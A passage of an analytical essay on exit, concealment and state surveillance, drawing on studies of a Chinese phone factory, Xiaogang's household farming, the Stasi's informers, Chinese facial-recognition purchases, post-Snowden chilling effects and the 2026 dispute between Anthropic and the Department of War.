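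Leaving may be legal but financially ruinous for adults too. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court denied any share of a Hutterite farming colony's assets to men the colony had expelled after they joined another church. The men had worked there for years, but the colony held all property in common. A dissenter who risks the same loss may decide to keep quiet.

Children cannot choose to leave, and adults decide how much they learn about the alternatives. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the court had not considered what most of the children wanted. Nozick wrote that children must somehow learn what other communities offer, but he did not explain who would make sure they did.

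Okin's objection defeats the idea that a bare right to leave is enough. For the right to be usable, someone outside the group has to know that a child exists, that she is learning to read, and that nobody has forced her to marry. An adult may need money and somewhere to go. Protecting the right therefore requires birth registration, some checks on schooling, and a way to reach outside help, but it doesn't require an authority to watch worship, conversation or family life. Inspectors will sometimes abuse even these powers, as Kukathas could reply, but without any inspection the group's leaders decide who gets to leave, and outsiders can't tell whether members stay by choice.

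### Moving between rulers in Europe

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that being able to leave a state also helped new ideas survive. Between about 1500 and 1700, Europe had many rival states, and a thinker persecuted by one ruler could often find protection under another. Thomas Hobbes moved to Paris in 1640 because he feared Parliament, and returned to England after *Leviathan* offended the royalist exiles and French clergy around him. John Locke spent most of the 1680s in the Dutch Republic. Mokyr adds that Europe's political division helped because scholars shared Latin, printed books and a network of letters, so an exile kept the same readers.

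Serafinelli and Tabellini (2022), in *Creativity over Time and Space*, matched thousands of notable Europeans born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries with data on cities. Cities whose institutions protected political and economic freedoms and local autonomy produced and attracted more creative people. City size and wages did not predict where such people clustered. These results fit Mokyr's argument, but they are correlations and can't separate the benefit of being able to move from the benefit of freedom in the city itself.

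One objection to Mokyr is that many regions were politically divided without having a scientific revolution, including medieval Europe and, for long periods, India. Zomia sheltered dissenters too. Scott describes a reformist Buddhist sect that seems to have fled from the Burmese heartland to the Shan Hills in the late nineteenth century, and he suspects that others had done so before. Such sects could survive in the hills, but they had nothing like Europe's network for spreading their ideas. Rival rulers could also agree on whom to persecute. Michael Servetus escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553, but Protestant Geneva burned him for heresy a few months later. Political division therefore helped most when rulers disagreed about what to forbid and when ideas could cross their borders.

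### Charter cities and borders that monitoring can cross

Charter cities are new settlements with their own business rules and often a private manager. Their founders hope to compete for residents. The best known is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. It relied on a 2013 law that let special zones set their own taxes and regulations and settle commercial disputes, though Honduran criminal law still applied.

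The Honduran Congress repealed that law unanimously in April 2022. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning. Próspera kept operating, arguing that an investment treaty and a promise of fifty years of legal stability protected it. Its parent company is seeking about $10.8 billion from Honduras in international arbitration, close to a third of the country's annual output.

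Próspera therefore entered 2026 without a valid basis in Honduran law, though its claim that it was entitled to one was still pending. The National Party, which had created the zones, regained the presidency that January, but a president can't overturn a constitutional ruling alone. Other projects are more secure legally because they claim less independence. Itana, in Nigeria, operates inside an existing free-trade zone under national law. In either case, the host state decides how much independence the city has, and a later government can revoke it. People who move to such a city live under different rules but remain subject to the host state's power.

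Even people who leave a country may remain visible to its government. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and a 2010 law pushes foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. More than a hundred jurisdictions now automatically exchange data on foreigners' bank accounts under a standard from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These rules make tax evasion harder, which most voters probably welcome.

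Authoritarian governments also pursue critics abroad. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical incidents of this kind by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024, including killings, abductions and unlawful deportations. In 2018, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, and linked it to Saudi Arabia. Monitoring exiles once required agents to follow them and read what they wrote, but AI can now do much of the reading.

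A small change to the model of exit and voice shows how this weakens the threat to leave. Suppose a state keeps a share *r* of a citizen's value to it even after she goes, for example by taxing her abroad. If it ignores her protest and she leaves, it now has 1 + *rL* instead of 1, so it will give way only if *L* is greater than 1/(1 − *r*). When *r* is one half, she has to be worth more than twice what the state took from her for it to give way. When *r* reaches 1, the state loses nothing if she leaves. Threats against an exile or her relatives at home instead lower *E* until she no longer dares to go.

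Exit still puts pressure on rulers who lose workers, investment or soldiers when people leave, because a government that can monitor an engineer abroad still loses her work. Her safety increasingly depends on the country that receives her. If that country hands her data to the government she left, or does nothing about spyware on her phone, crossing the border protects her much less than the hills once protected a runaway from the king's register.

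## Hidden experiments in a Chinese factory and a Chinese village

People who can neither leave an organisation nor persuade it to change sometimes break its rules in secret. In a phone factory in southern China, workers hid faster methods from their managers. In the village of Xiaogang, hungry farmers secretly divided up collective land. Advocates of unmonitored spaces often cite both cases as evidence that innovation depends on such spaces. It is less clear whether the workers and farmers needed secrecy or only their superiors' permission to depart from the rules.

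### What the factory workers hid

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, describes the world's second largest mobile-phone factory, which he calls Precision. Its managers had designed it so they could see everything. They had a clear view across huge production floors, hat colours showed each person's role, and computers reported output and quality in real time.

Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were. The students recorded about 800 hours of observation over a month. Their co-workers soon taught them both a quick way of doing a job and the official way, which they were to use whenever a manager came past. Under the official procedure, for example, workers attached bar-code labels one at a time and later took every circuit board back out of its rack to scan it. In practice, workers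 scanned the labels while they were still on the roll and applied them in batches, which one student judged at least four times as fast.

Workers also cut the fingertips off their protective gloves and put extra people at slow stations, then sent the extras away before an inspection. On one line, the person who kept the whiteboard wrote down 240 units for every hour without checking the computer's count. Junior supervisors acted as lookouts, and the coloured hats made managers easy to spot from a distance. Bernstein saw output fall on the lines that managers were watching.

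The factory paid a flat rate per shift, so nobody earned more by working faster. Workers told the students that a good method kept production moving, and that hiding it took less effort than defending it. A training coordinator with nine years at the factory said managers always asked how much a new idea was worth, but "we don't have the kind of data they want." Workers could only get that data by trying the idea on a running line, which the rules forbade.

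### The curtain experiment

Bernstein returned ten months later, planning to make the lines more visible and measure the effect. He had engineers hang a curtain between two lines to keep the workers on one from influencing the other. A worker then said they could get much more done with curtains all the way around, and Bernstein decided to test her idea instead.

The factory ran 16 lines that made USB sticks for mobile data, and each line had a day crew and a night crew. Bernstein picked two lines at random and enclosed them in curtains for five months, from late June to November 2009. This gave him four crews behind curtains to compare with 28 others. The factory's computers counted the defect-free units each crew made per hour.

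Before the curtains went up, the crews on the two chosen lines averaged 216.0 units an hour and the rest averaged 219.1. Afterwards the curtained crews averaged 240.0 and the rest 218.2. The gain from the curtains was (240.0 − 216.0) − (218.2 − 219.1) = 24.9 units, or about 11.5 percent. Bernstein's summary gives a gain of as much as 10 to 15 percent. When he allowed for lasting differences between lines, his estimates dropped to between 14.5 and 16.7 units (7 or 8 percent).

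Every version of the estimate is positive, but only two places on the factory floor had curtains. A better supervisor arriving on either line that summer could account for part of the gain. People may also work harder because they know someone is studying them. Bernstein argues that this can't explain the result, because the night crews thought the curtains were there for the day crews, and night output rose more. But the crews swapped shifts roughly once a month, which weakens his argument. He also couldn't remove the curtains to see whether output fell, because the factory entered its busiest season and then changed products.

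The workers gave three reasons for the improvement, which they considered about equally important. They could fix temporary problems without waiting for approval, they could try out new methods, and they lost less time to interruptions and to acting out the official procedure. In the first week the students counted 16 innovations. One dealt with the testing software, which was in English, so workers had been stopping to fetch an engineer whenever a red error message appeared. Now they copied the messages down, and a junior supervisor had them translated and posted the translations beside the computers.

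The curtain gave individual workers no privacy. People inside could see one another's work better than before, because they no longer had to disguise it, and they learned neighbouring jobs by watching. They asked for a large screen inside the curtain showing the line's true output. Managers could still walk in and see the count of good units in real time. After about a month, the company's analysts noticed the higher figures, and many people came to see what was different.

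Managers therefore couldn't see the workers' methods for a few weeks, but they always knew the results. Like the foresters' timber tables, the count of those results was incomplete. It covered defects that the factory's tests could find, but not an injury to a bare fingertip or a fault that appeared after a year of use, so a shortcut that caused problems of that kind would have looked like an improvement.

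### Other evidence on watching people work

Research on other workplaces gives no reason to expect a gain this large everywhere. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples of workers and found that monitoring increased stress, with no evidence that it improved performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples and found almost no average effect on performance. An average near zero could mean that monitoring makes little difference, or that it improves performance in some jobs and harms it in others.

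The second possibility has some support. *The Invisible Eye* reports that employees handled calls better when their employer assessed them at shorter intervals. Someone who listens to a call can usually tell whether it went well, whereas a factory manager who sees an unfamiliar hand movement can't easily tell a clever shortcut from a mistake. Who is watching may also matter. Bernstein cites research by Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti, who found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when in sight of a more productive colleague.

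Few studies have looked at monitoring by AI so far. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) ran experiments in which participants believed that either a person or an AI system was monitoring them. Those who thought it was an AI felt less autonomous and complained more, and in a brainstorming task they came up with fewer ideas. They minded less if they believed the purpose was to help them improve. These were short tasks, and people might get used to such monitoring over months of real work.

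AI could also expose what the workers at Precision were hiding. The factory's computers counted finished units but did not record how workers made them. A camera above each station, with software that compared every movement to the official procedure, would have caught the bar-code trick on the first day. The software might have helped the workers, since it could also have measured how much faster the trick was and given them the data they lacked. But if a manager had reprimanded them or raised the hourly target in response, they would have learned to stop looking for tricks.

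### What happened to patents when the saloons closed

New ideas also come from conversation, and the history of American alcohol laws provides one of the best tests of how much this matters. Before national prohibition began in 1920, counties could decide whether to allow saloons until their state banned alcohol. A state ban closed the places where many men in "wet" counties talked after work, but changed little in counties that were already "dry".

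In *Bar Talk*, Andrews (2021) compared patents in the two kinds of county before and after these state bans. A county that was turning against alcohol might also have been turning against new ideas, so he used only counties whose local laws had not changed for at least five years. In his main sample, their voters had also taken the same side in the state referendum. Patents in the formerly wet counties fell by 8 to 18 percent relative to the dry ones. The fall was largest in the first three years, and patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years.

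The Cato Institute's *Bar Talk*, Andrews's summary of a later version, puts the drop at 13 to 35 percent. It also reports that patenting by people who already held patents did not recover within five years, so newer inventors must have produced most of the rebound. Several checks suggest that the loss of the saloons caused the drop. Patents by women, who rarely went to saloons, hardly fell. In states where voters rejected prohibition in a referendum, patenting did not fall in wet counties.

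However, the police knew where the saloons were, and a rival could listen from the next table. The ban took away a place to meet informally, and people eventually found others, including illegal bars. Surveillance that made people afraid to meet might do similar damage, but Andrews's results can't show how much, because they measure the effect of losing a meeting place, not of losing privacy.

### Xiaogang: the legend and the record

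Xiaogang is a small village in Fengyang, a poor county in Anhui province. In 1978, Chinese farmers worked collective fields in production teams and received a share of the harvest. Late that year, during a severe drought, representatives of 18 households met in secret and agreed to divide their team's fields. Each household would deliver a fixed amount to the state and keep whatever else it grew.

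WFSU's *The Secret Document That Transformed China* (2012) reports that the farmers thought the agreement might get them executed. According to The World of Chinese's *The Xiaogang Experiment* (2020), they promised to raise the children of any farmer who was killed. The hut where they signed is now a national heritage site with an exhibition hall nearby (Xu, *Anhui Xiaogang Village*, 2024).

Accounts differ on the date of the signing and, more seriously, on the size of earlier harvests. The 8964 Museum dates the signing to 24 November, but *China Footprint*, from the state broadcaster CGTN, puts it in December. The World of Chinese reports that the village grew 66 tonnes of grain in 1979, as much as it grew from 1955 to 1970 combined. Fu's *Xiaogang Village* also gives 66 tonnes but equates it with the total for the previous five years. The first comparison implies an average of about 4 tonnes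 a year and the second about 13. Both can be true only if harvests had more than tripled under collective farming, which is not what either account describes.

Unger, in *Abandoning Collective Farming and the Effects on Labour*, confirms that farmers in two poor, remote counties, one in Anhui and one in Guizhou, secretly began dividing land in 1978 and 1979. But he rejects the official account that farmers all over China then spontaneously did the same. In 1983 he interviewed 28 emigrants who had just visited their home villages in 11 provinces. In 24 of those villages, officials far above the village had made the decision on their own. Villagers or their team leaders had taken the initiative in only two, one of them in Fengyang. The sample is small, but the interviewees spoke in Hong Kong and had little reason to repeat or contradict the official version.

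### How officials came to accept it

Xiaogang's secret did not last long. In April 1979 the county's party secretary came to investigate rumours about the village and, according to *The Xiaogang Experiment*, chose to ignore what the farmers were doing. Anhui's party secretary, Wan Li, later visited and praised the farmers. In January 1980 his provincial committee endorsed household farming.

The central government still opposed household farming. Zhao, who worked in the party's rural policy office from 1982, describes the sequence in *Pluralism powered China's rural reform*. The party meeting of December 1978, which many histories treat as the start of China's reforms, explicitly prohibited dividing land among households. When Wan Li left Anhui for a post in Beijing in 1980, his successor reversed the policy. That autumn the central government allowed household farming only in areas so poor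 that they lived on state grain and loans, and it expected them to return to collective work within three to five years. As late as March 1981 it told other areas not to adopt the system. It gave general approval only in 1982, and a year later it called household farming "a great creation of Chinese farmers".

Farmers had tried this before. Some divided land in 1957, and in 1961 Anhui's party chief, Zeng Xisheng, promoted household contracts across the province. Farmers liked them and the results were good, but higher authorities ended the experiment within a year. Zhao argues that the reform succeeded around 1980 because Deng Xiaoping's return in 1977 had left the top leadership divided, and no faction could impose its policy on the others. An official who tolerated an illegal experiment might now find a protector in Beijing. Bold farmers and sympathetic local officials, he concludes, cannot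 explain the success. Exiled thinkers in Europe had benefited from divisions among rulers in much the same way.

Zhao can't isolate the effect of divided leadership because Mao's death in 1976 and the drought of 1978 changed much else at the same time. But the failure in 1961 shows that even a successful local experiment with a provincial leader's support could not survive when a united leadership opposed it.

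### How much household farming added

By the end of 1983, 98 percent of production teams had switched to household farming, compared with 1 percent four years earlier. Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, used provincial data to separate the effect of the switch from those of other reforms, such as the higher crop prices the state began paying in 1979. He estimated that the switch accounted for about half of the growth in farm output between 1978 and 1984. Output grew by 7.7 percent a year in that period, up from 2.9 percent between 1952 and 1978.

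Economists usually explain the effect by the difficulty of monitoring farm work. A team leader could not tell who was weeding carefully, so people who did it badly lost little. Once a household kept its own surplus, nobody needed to check how hard it worked.

In *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, Sun and Chen review the dispute that followed. Most studies find that household farming helped, but their estimates of how much vary widely. The most serious challenge came from a 2012 dissertation by Xu, who noticed that Lin had compared each year's crops with the share of teams that had switched by the end of that year. Some of the growth might therefore have come before the switch. When Xu used the previous year's share instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

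Sun and Chen tried to settle the question by isolating the effect of household farming. To do this, they used bad weather, which had pushed provinces to adopt it. They found a significant benefit, larger than the standard method suggests. Their approach assumes that bad weather in one year affects later harvests only by encouraging reform. But a drought might also reduce later harvests by leaving farmers with fewer draught animals or less seed, so their result doesn't fully answer Xu. Production teams may also have under-reported their harvests before the reform to reduce what they owed the state. If so, part of the recorded growth was grain that villages had previously hidden.

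Whatever the true figure is, it measures the value of household farming, not the value of secrecy. The idea of household farming was decades old, and most villages adopted it on orders from above. Secrecy gave Xiaogang time to bring in one harvest, which sympathetic officials could then cite.

The change also had losers. In the villages Unger asked about, roughly a quarter of households opposed it, including many headed by women or by men too weak for heavy work. Officials in most of these villages gave them no say and imposed family farming as completely as they had once imposed collectives.

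### Concealment or permission

While Xiaogang's status was still uncertain, the Chinese government openly set up other experiments. In 1980 it created special economic zones in Shenzhen and three other coastal cities, where foreign companies could invest under looser rules and lower taxes. Leaders in Guangdong had asked for more freedom partly because so many people were fleeing the province for Hong Kong. The central government knew where the zones were and what they were for, and could have closed them.

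Regulatory sandboxes apply a similar approach to individual companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an early one in 2016. A company with an unusual financial product explains what it wants to test and how it will protect customers. If the regulator agrees, the company can try the product on a limited number of people under supervision. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering. Investors evidently value a place in the sandbox, though the extra capital doesn't show that the products were any better.

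So innovation doesn't always need secrecy. When trials are open, other people can also learn from the failures and stop any trial that is hurting its participants. Even household farming needed open approval before it could spread across the country.

But an authority can only permit something it is willing to consider. No official could have licensed Xiaogang's experiment in the month the party repeated its ban. At Precision, senior managers said they wanted ideas from the lines, but the suggestion box on every line stayed empty. Middle managers had little to gain from approving a trial that might slow production, and without a trial they could not judge whether a method worked. A sandbox has the same weakness if applicants must make a convincing case before they have any evidence.

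The curtain avoided this problem by letting workers try methods without justifying them first, while managers kept checking the results. This arrangement is probably the most useful thing to copy from the factory, and AI could make it easier by checking results more cheaply. It is suitable only where bad results show up quickly and a failed experiment does little harm to anyone else. Small changes to USB stick assembly meet both conditions, as did one village's harvest, but an experiment with a dangerous virus meets neither.

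### The famine that false reports helped to cause

Concealing results can be far more dangerous than concealing methods. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which merged China's farms into huge communes and set impossible production targets. Local officials who reported ordinary harvests risked punishment, so many greatly exaggerated theirs. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for that year, when the true figure was around 200 million.

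Such claims helped determine how much grain the state collected. In 1959 the harvest fell sharply, but the state collected more grain than the year before and kept exporting it. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of between 16.5 million and 45 million deaths. It found that more people died in regions that produced more food per person, the opposite of the normal pattern. Officials had set higher quotas for those regions in advance and did not reduce them when the crops fell short.

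At Precision, a false whiteboard did little harm because the computers kept a true count. China's leaders had no independent count in 1958, and accurate figures might have saved millions of people if the leaders had acted on them. A government that doesn't know whether its people have enough to eat is therefore dangerous, however much its ignorance protects them in other ways.

Yet Zhao notes that Mao toured the countryside several times in 1958, and that in those decades ministers spent months in villages, often under false names. He argues that policy moved further from farmers' needs as leaders became more involved. Local officials prepared for important visitors, in some places by transplanting rice from several fields into one to make the crop look impossibly dense. Similarly, the factory workers put on full gloves for a visiting customer. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai,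 criticised the Great Leap in a letter to Mao, who dismissed him and continued the campaign.

Some villagers survived because the state did not see everything. Officials searched homes for grain they believed farmers were hiding. In *Catastrophe and Contention in Rural China* (2008), Ralph Thaxton describes a village in Henan where people stayed alive by eating unripe crops in the fields, before collectors could take them. The state took too much, so villagers hid food from it. Officials also hid the villagers' hunger from the state, which could have sent relief.

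Satellites can now estimate a harvest by observing fields instead of families, without relying on official reports. Such estimates would have exposed the false harvest claims of 1958. But a leader who dismissed his defence minister for criticising the policy could just as easily have dismissed the analyst who brought him the figures. His collectors might also have used the same images to find the fields the villagers were eating from.

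## East Germany's informers: the measured costs of state surveillance

The workers at Precision could hide their methods from managers because everyone on the line kept the secret. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, made that kind of trust risky by recruiting informers among colleagues, neighbours and friends. It recruited far more informers in some places than in others, which has allowed economists to estimate the harm the spying did.

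### The informer network

East Germany set up the Stasi in 1950 and expanded it after a wave of strikes and demonstrations in June 1953. By 1989 the Stasi had about 189,000 informers, or one for roughly every 90 citizens, according to the German Federal Archives' *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. It also had about 85,000 regular employees. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly met a Stasi officer to report on people they knew. Some agreed out of political conviction and others because they hoped for advantages at work or feared reprisals. Officers chose whom to approach and generally turned volunteers away.

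The Stasi preferred quiet punishments to trials. It could keep a student out of university, block a promotion, or spread half-true rumours until someone's friends no longer trusted him. Relatives often suffered too. Most people knew that the Stasi had a network of informers but not who they were.

### Comparing counties across a district border

The Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already unusual, so a simple comparison of counties can mislead. After reunification, people from heavily spied-on counties trusted strangers slightly more than people from other counties did.

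Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, dealt with this problem by pairing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. They could do this because Berlin made almost all decisions for East Germany's districts, but each Stasi district office decided how to secure its own territory. They also predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, so that the county's own characteristics would not drive the result.

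Their data came from a household survey that began in East Germany in June 1990. They classified people by where they had lived in 1989 and followed them until 2010, even if they moved. In the average county, 0.38 percent of residents were informers who actively spied, and the share ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent across counties. The table gives the estimated effects of raising this share by one standard deviation (SD, a measure of how much a quantity varies), which is about 14 more informers per 10,000 residents.

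| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 SD lower |
| Reciprocal behaviour | 0.18 SD lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 SD lower |
| Political engagement | 0.18 SD lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
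| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or about 5 percent |

Turnout was already lower in heavily spied-on counties in the 1990 elections. Citizens could not read their Stasi files until 1992, so later revelations can't explain the lower turnout. The effects on income and unemployment did not appear until the mid-1990s, and Lichter and colleagues could still detect them in the late 2000s. The effects were smaller for people born after 1973, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime. The version published in 2021 reports the same lasting loss of trust.

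### How far to believe the estimates

There is fairly good evidence that only spying changed at district borders. Districts could not make laws, and the paired counties had similar industries in the 1980s. The counties had also been similar in religion, voting and unemployment before the Stasi existed.

The differences in spying were modest, however. The share of informers in neighbouring counties differed by an average of 0.121 percentage points within a district and 0.149 across a district border. The study also covers only 14 districts. When Lichter and colleagues applied two stricter statistical tests, the effect on self-employment was no longer significant, though the other results held.

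The estimates also combine the effects of monitoring and enforcement. Controlling for political arrests barely changes them, but the Stasi mostly punished people in other ways. People in heavily spied-on counties had 0.28 fewer years of education, which could account for about half of the loss of income. The Stasi kept some of them out of university. Yet the effect on schooling was at least as large for the youngest adults, who had the best chance to resume their studies after 1990. Lost trust or ambition therefore probably mattered too.

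The economists claim that the Stasi could explain up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany. They reached this figure by extending their estimate to an East Germany with no informers. Removing all informers would be a drop of 2.84 standard deviations, which would raise wages by about 17 percent, equal to 44 percent of the 39 percent wage gap. But every county had informers, so nobody knows whether the effect stays proportional down to zero.

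D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022), in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, used the same survey and much the same borders but reached different conclusions. They found no significant effect on income or university education, and they report none on trust. They found that surveillance made people conform. People from heavily spied-on counties were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have non-mortgage loans, which many Germans disapprove of. They were also more worried about immigration and less likely to hold far-left or far-right views, whereas Lichter and colleagues found weak signs that they were more likely to hold such views.

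Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. D'Acunto and colleagues studied only heads of household, followed them for longer, and did not use district averages to predict each county's share of informers. Still, results that change this much between two reasonable analyses of the same people are imprecise. Both teams found that living among more informers affected people's attitudes decades after the Stasi had gone, but the evidence that it made them poorer is weaker.

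### Machines in place of neighbours

Lichter and colleagues expect electronic surveillance to damage trust between people less than informers do, because a camera doesn't give anyone a reason to suspect a friend. They think it could still reduce trust in institutions. If surveillance mainly makes people conform, as D'Acunto and colleagues argue, replacing informers with machines may help less, because people who conform to avoid punishment need only believe that someone will find out.

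Machines can also watch more people than informers could, and a government can use both. In 2010, one Chinese police chief boasted of having recruited one in 33 local residents as informants. Chinese police have since bought large numbers of facial-recognition systems, and *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies the effects of these purchases.

Economists matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, the economists looked at weather that tends to bring people onto the streets, because later protest counts would also reflect the fact that police buy these systems where they expect trouble. Such weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology. Facial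 recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect.

This is good evidence that the systems suppressed some protest. But the protest counts depend on news coverage, so they would exaggerate the effect if surveillance also made people less willing to talk to reporters. Beraja and colleagues think censorship is a small problem because the authorities have generally tolerated reports of local unrest. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

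The purchases also helped the companies that sold the systems. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was releasing about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts raised output more than contracts with other public bodies in similar places. Access to government data is a likely reason. A 2018 police contract required a system covering at least 30 million people, and software trained on that many faces can have other uses.

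Surveillance therefore doesn't stifle all innovation, and government money can support a good deal of innovation. But the study counted new products from companies that sell surveillance or work in the same industry. It did not measure whether people under surveillance started fewer businesses or kept unorthodox ideas to themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that state surveillance can reduce creativity by undermining people's sense of autonomy and competence, but it bases this on psychological theory and acknowledges that the social effects of China's system remain unclear.

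East Germany offers a little direct evidence. An early version of the Stasi study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), reported fewer patents per person where there were more informers. That version used a different method for its economic results than the later one, which does not include patents among its main outcomes. The lower rate of self-employment is consistent with the patent result, but it is one of the less secure findings. A state could have both a thriving surveillance industry and a population that takes fewer risks.

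### What people stopped reading after Snowden

Most research on chilling effects in democracies compares behavior before and after Snowden's revelations in June 2013. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Visits fell by 20 to 30 percent after the revelations, depending on the comparison. They had been rising before June 2013, and they kept falling for the remaining 14 months of data.

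Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google searches, first in 11 countries and later in 41. They asked people to rate how likely each of 282 search terms was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After June 2013, searches for the terms rated most risky fell by a few percent relative to the others. The drop was fairly short-lived in the United States but lasted longer abroad, where US law gives people less protection from the NSA.

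The sudden drops in both studies are hard to explain without Snowden's revelations. Penney's long decline is less convincing, because interest in terrorism also depends on the news. Other habits changed little. Sören Preibusch (2015), then at Microsoft Research, found that interest in privacy tools and settings rose after the revelations but soon returned to about its earlier level.

Some of the people who stopped searching may have been planning violence, but students and newspaper readers far outnumber terrorists among the readers of an article on al-Qaeda. Neither study could establish whether the people who stopped reading found the same information elsewhere or went without it. Citizens lose little by avoiding a subject for a few months, but they lose more if they avoid the subjects on which they might come to disagree with the law. The history of same-sex relationships is a better test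 of whether this happens than search data.

Both studies measured how people reacted to news of surveillance. The public could not react to the NSA's telephone archive while it was secret. Citizens cannot consent to monitoring they don't know about, but knowing about it causes the chill. A government can reduce the chill without secrecy by limiting what it monitors and giving people reason to believe it will keep to those limits.

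### How much crime cameras prevent

The best summary of the evidence on cameras is a 2019 review by Eric Piza and colleagues, which combined 76 evaluations from four decades. Crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The fall was 37 percent in car parks and about 12 percent in residential areas. Cameras had no significant effect on violent crime.

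Most of these evaluations were not randomised, and councils often install cameras after a year of high crime, when crime might have fallen anyway. Mikael Priks (2015) could test the effect more reliably because Stockholm installed cameras in its underground stations at different times. Crime fell by about 25 percent at stations in the city centre and did not fall elsewhere. The cameras deterred pickpockets and robbers, who plan ahead, but had no effect on assaults. Some of the crime moved to nearby streets.

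Cameras also help the police solve crimes. Matthew Ashby (2017) analysed about 250,000 offences on Britain's railways and found that investigators had footage in 45 percent of cases and considered it useful in 29 percent. Both shares would be lower in most places, because railways have unusually many cameras. Even so, cameras give a robbery victim a better chance of seeing the offender caught, and anyone arguing for unmonitored streets has to account for losing that benefit.

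AI may increase these benefits. In the review by Piza and colleagues, cameras worked better when staff actively watched the screens, and software can watch every screen all the time. Yet the largest measured benefit came from car parks, where the operator needs to see what happens around the vehicles but doesn't need to know each driver's name or where she went next. The evaluations support cameras in places with a crime problem but offer little evidence about the added value of joining thousands of cameras into a searchable record of everyone's movements.

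### Plate readers and purchased data in the United States

The United States has been building such records of movement. Flock's network of licence-plate readers lets a police department search cameras far outside its own area if other departments share their data. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country, including in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but documents released later showed that his officers had opened a death investigation.

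Agencies can also buy data. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to brokers, who sell the data. In January 2024 the NSA acknowledged, in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, that it buys some records of Americans' internet use without a warrant. US immigration authorities have bought tools for searching phone locations. The agencies argue that they don't need a warrant for data any company could buy.

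### What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned location records that police had demanded rather than bought. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage suggested he had been talking on a phone, but the police had no other leads. They obtained a geofence warrant covering phones within 150 metres of the building from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. Google first supplied anonymous records. The police narrowed the list twice, and Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

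The government argued that an hour or two of location data was too little to count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The Court answered that even a short record can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexual relationships, and that the police could pick any period from a database covering everyone. The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google keep the data. The Court rejected that too, comparing the records to emails and documents that people store with a company but still regard as their own.

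The second answer matters more for AI, because companies hold most of the data that governments would like machines to read. But the ruling does not ban police from getting location histories, as Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. A valid warrant may still be enough. The case also did not involve a broker willing to sell the data. The Court's reasoning about how much location data reveals applies equally to purchased records, but the government can still argue that a purchase is not a search.

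### Anthropic and the Department of War

Purchased data was also central to a dispute in early 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. The department already used Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

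On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the first exception. He wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up with what AI could do. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal, and that a supplier could not dictate how the military used its tools.

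The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

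The government had a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier that can veto surveillance could also veto something the public wants. But the government did not answer Amodei's point by saying that mass surveillance is illegal, because analysing purchased records may be lawful however many people they cover. If the department did not want to do this, the exception would hardly have restricted it.

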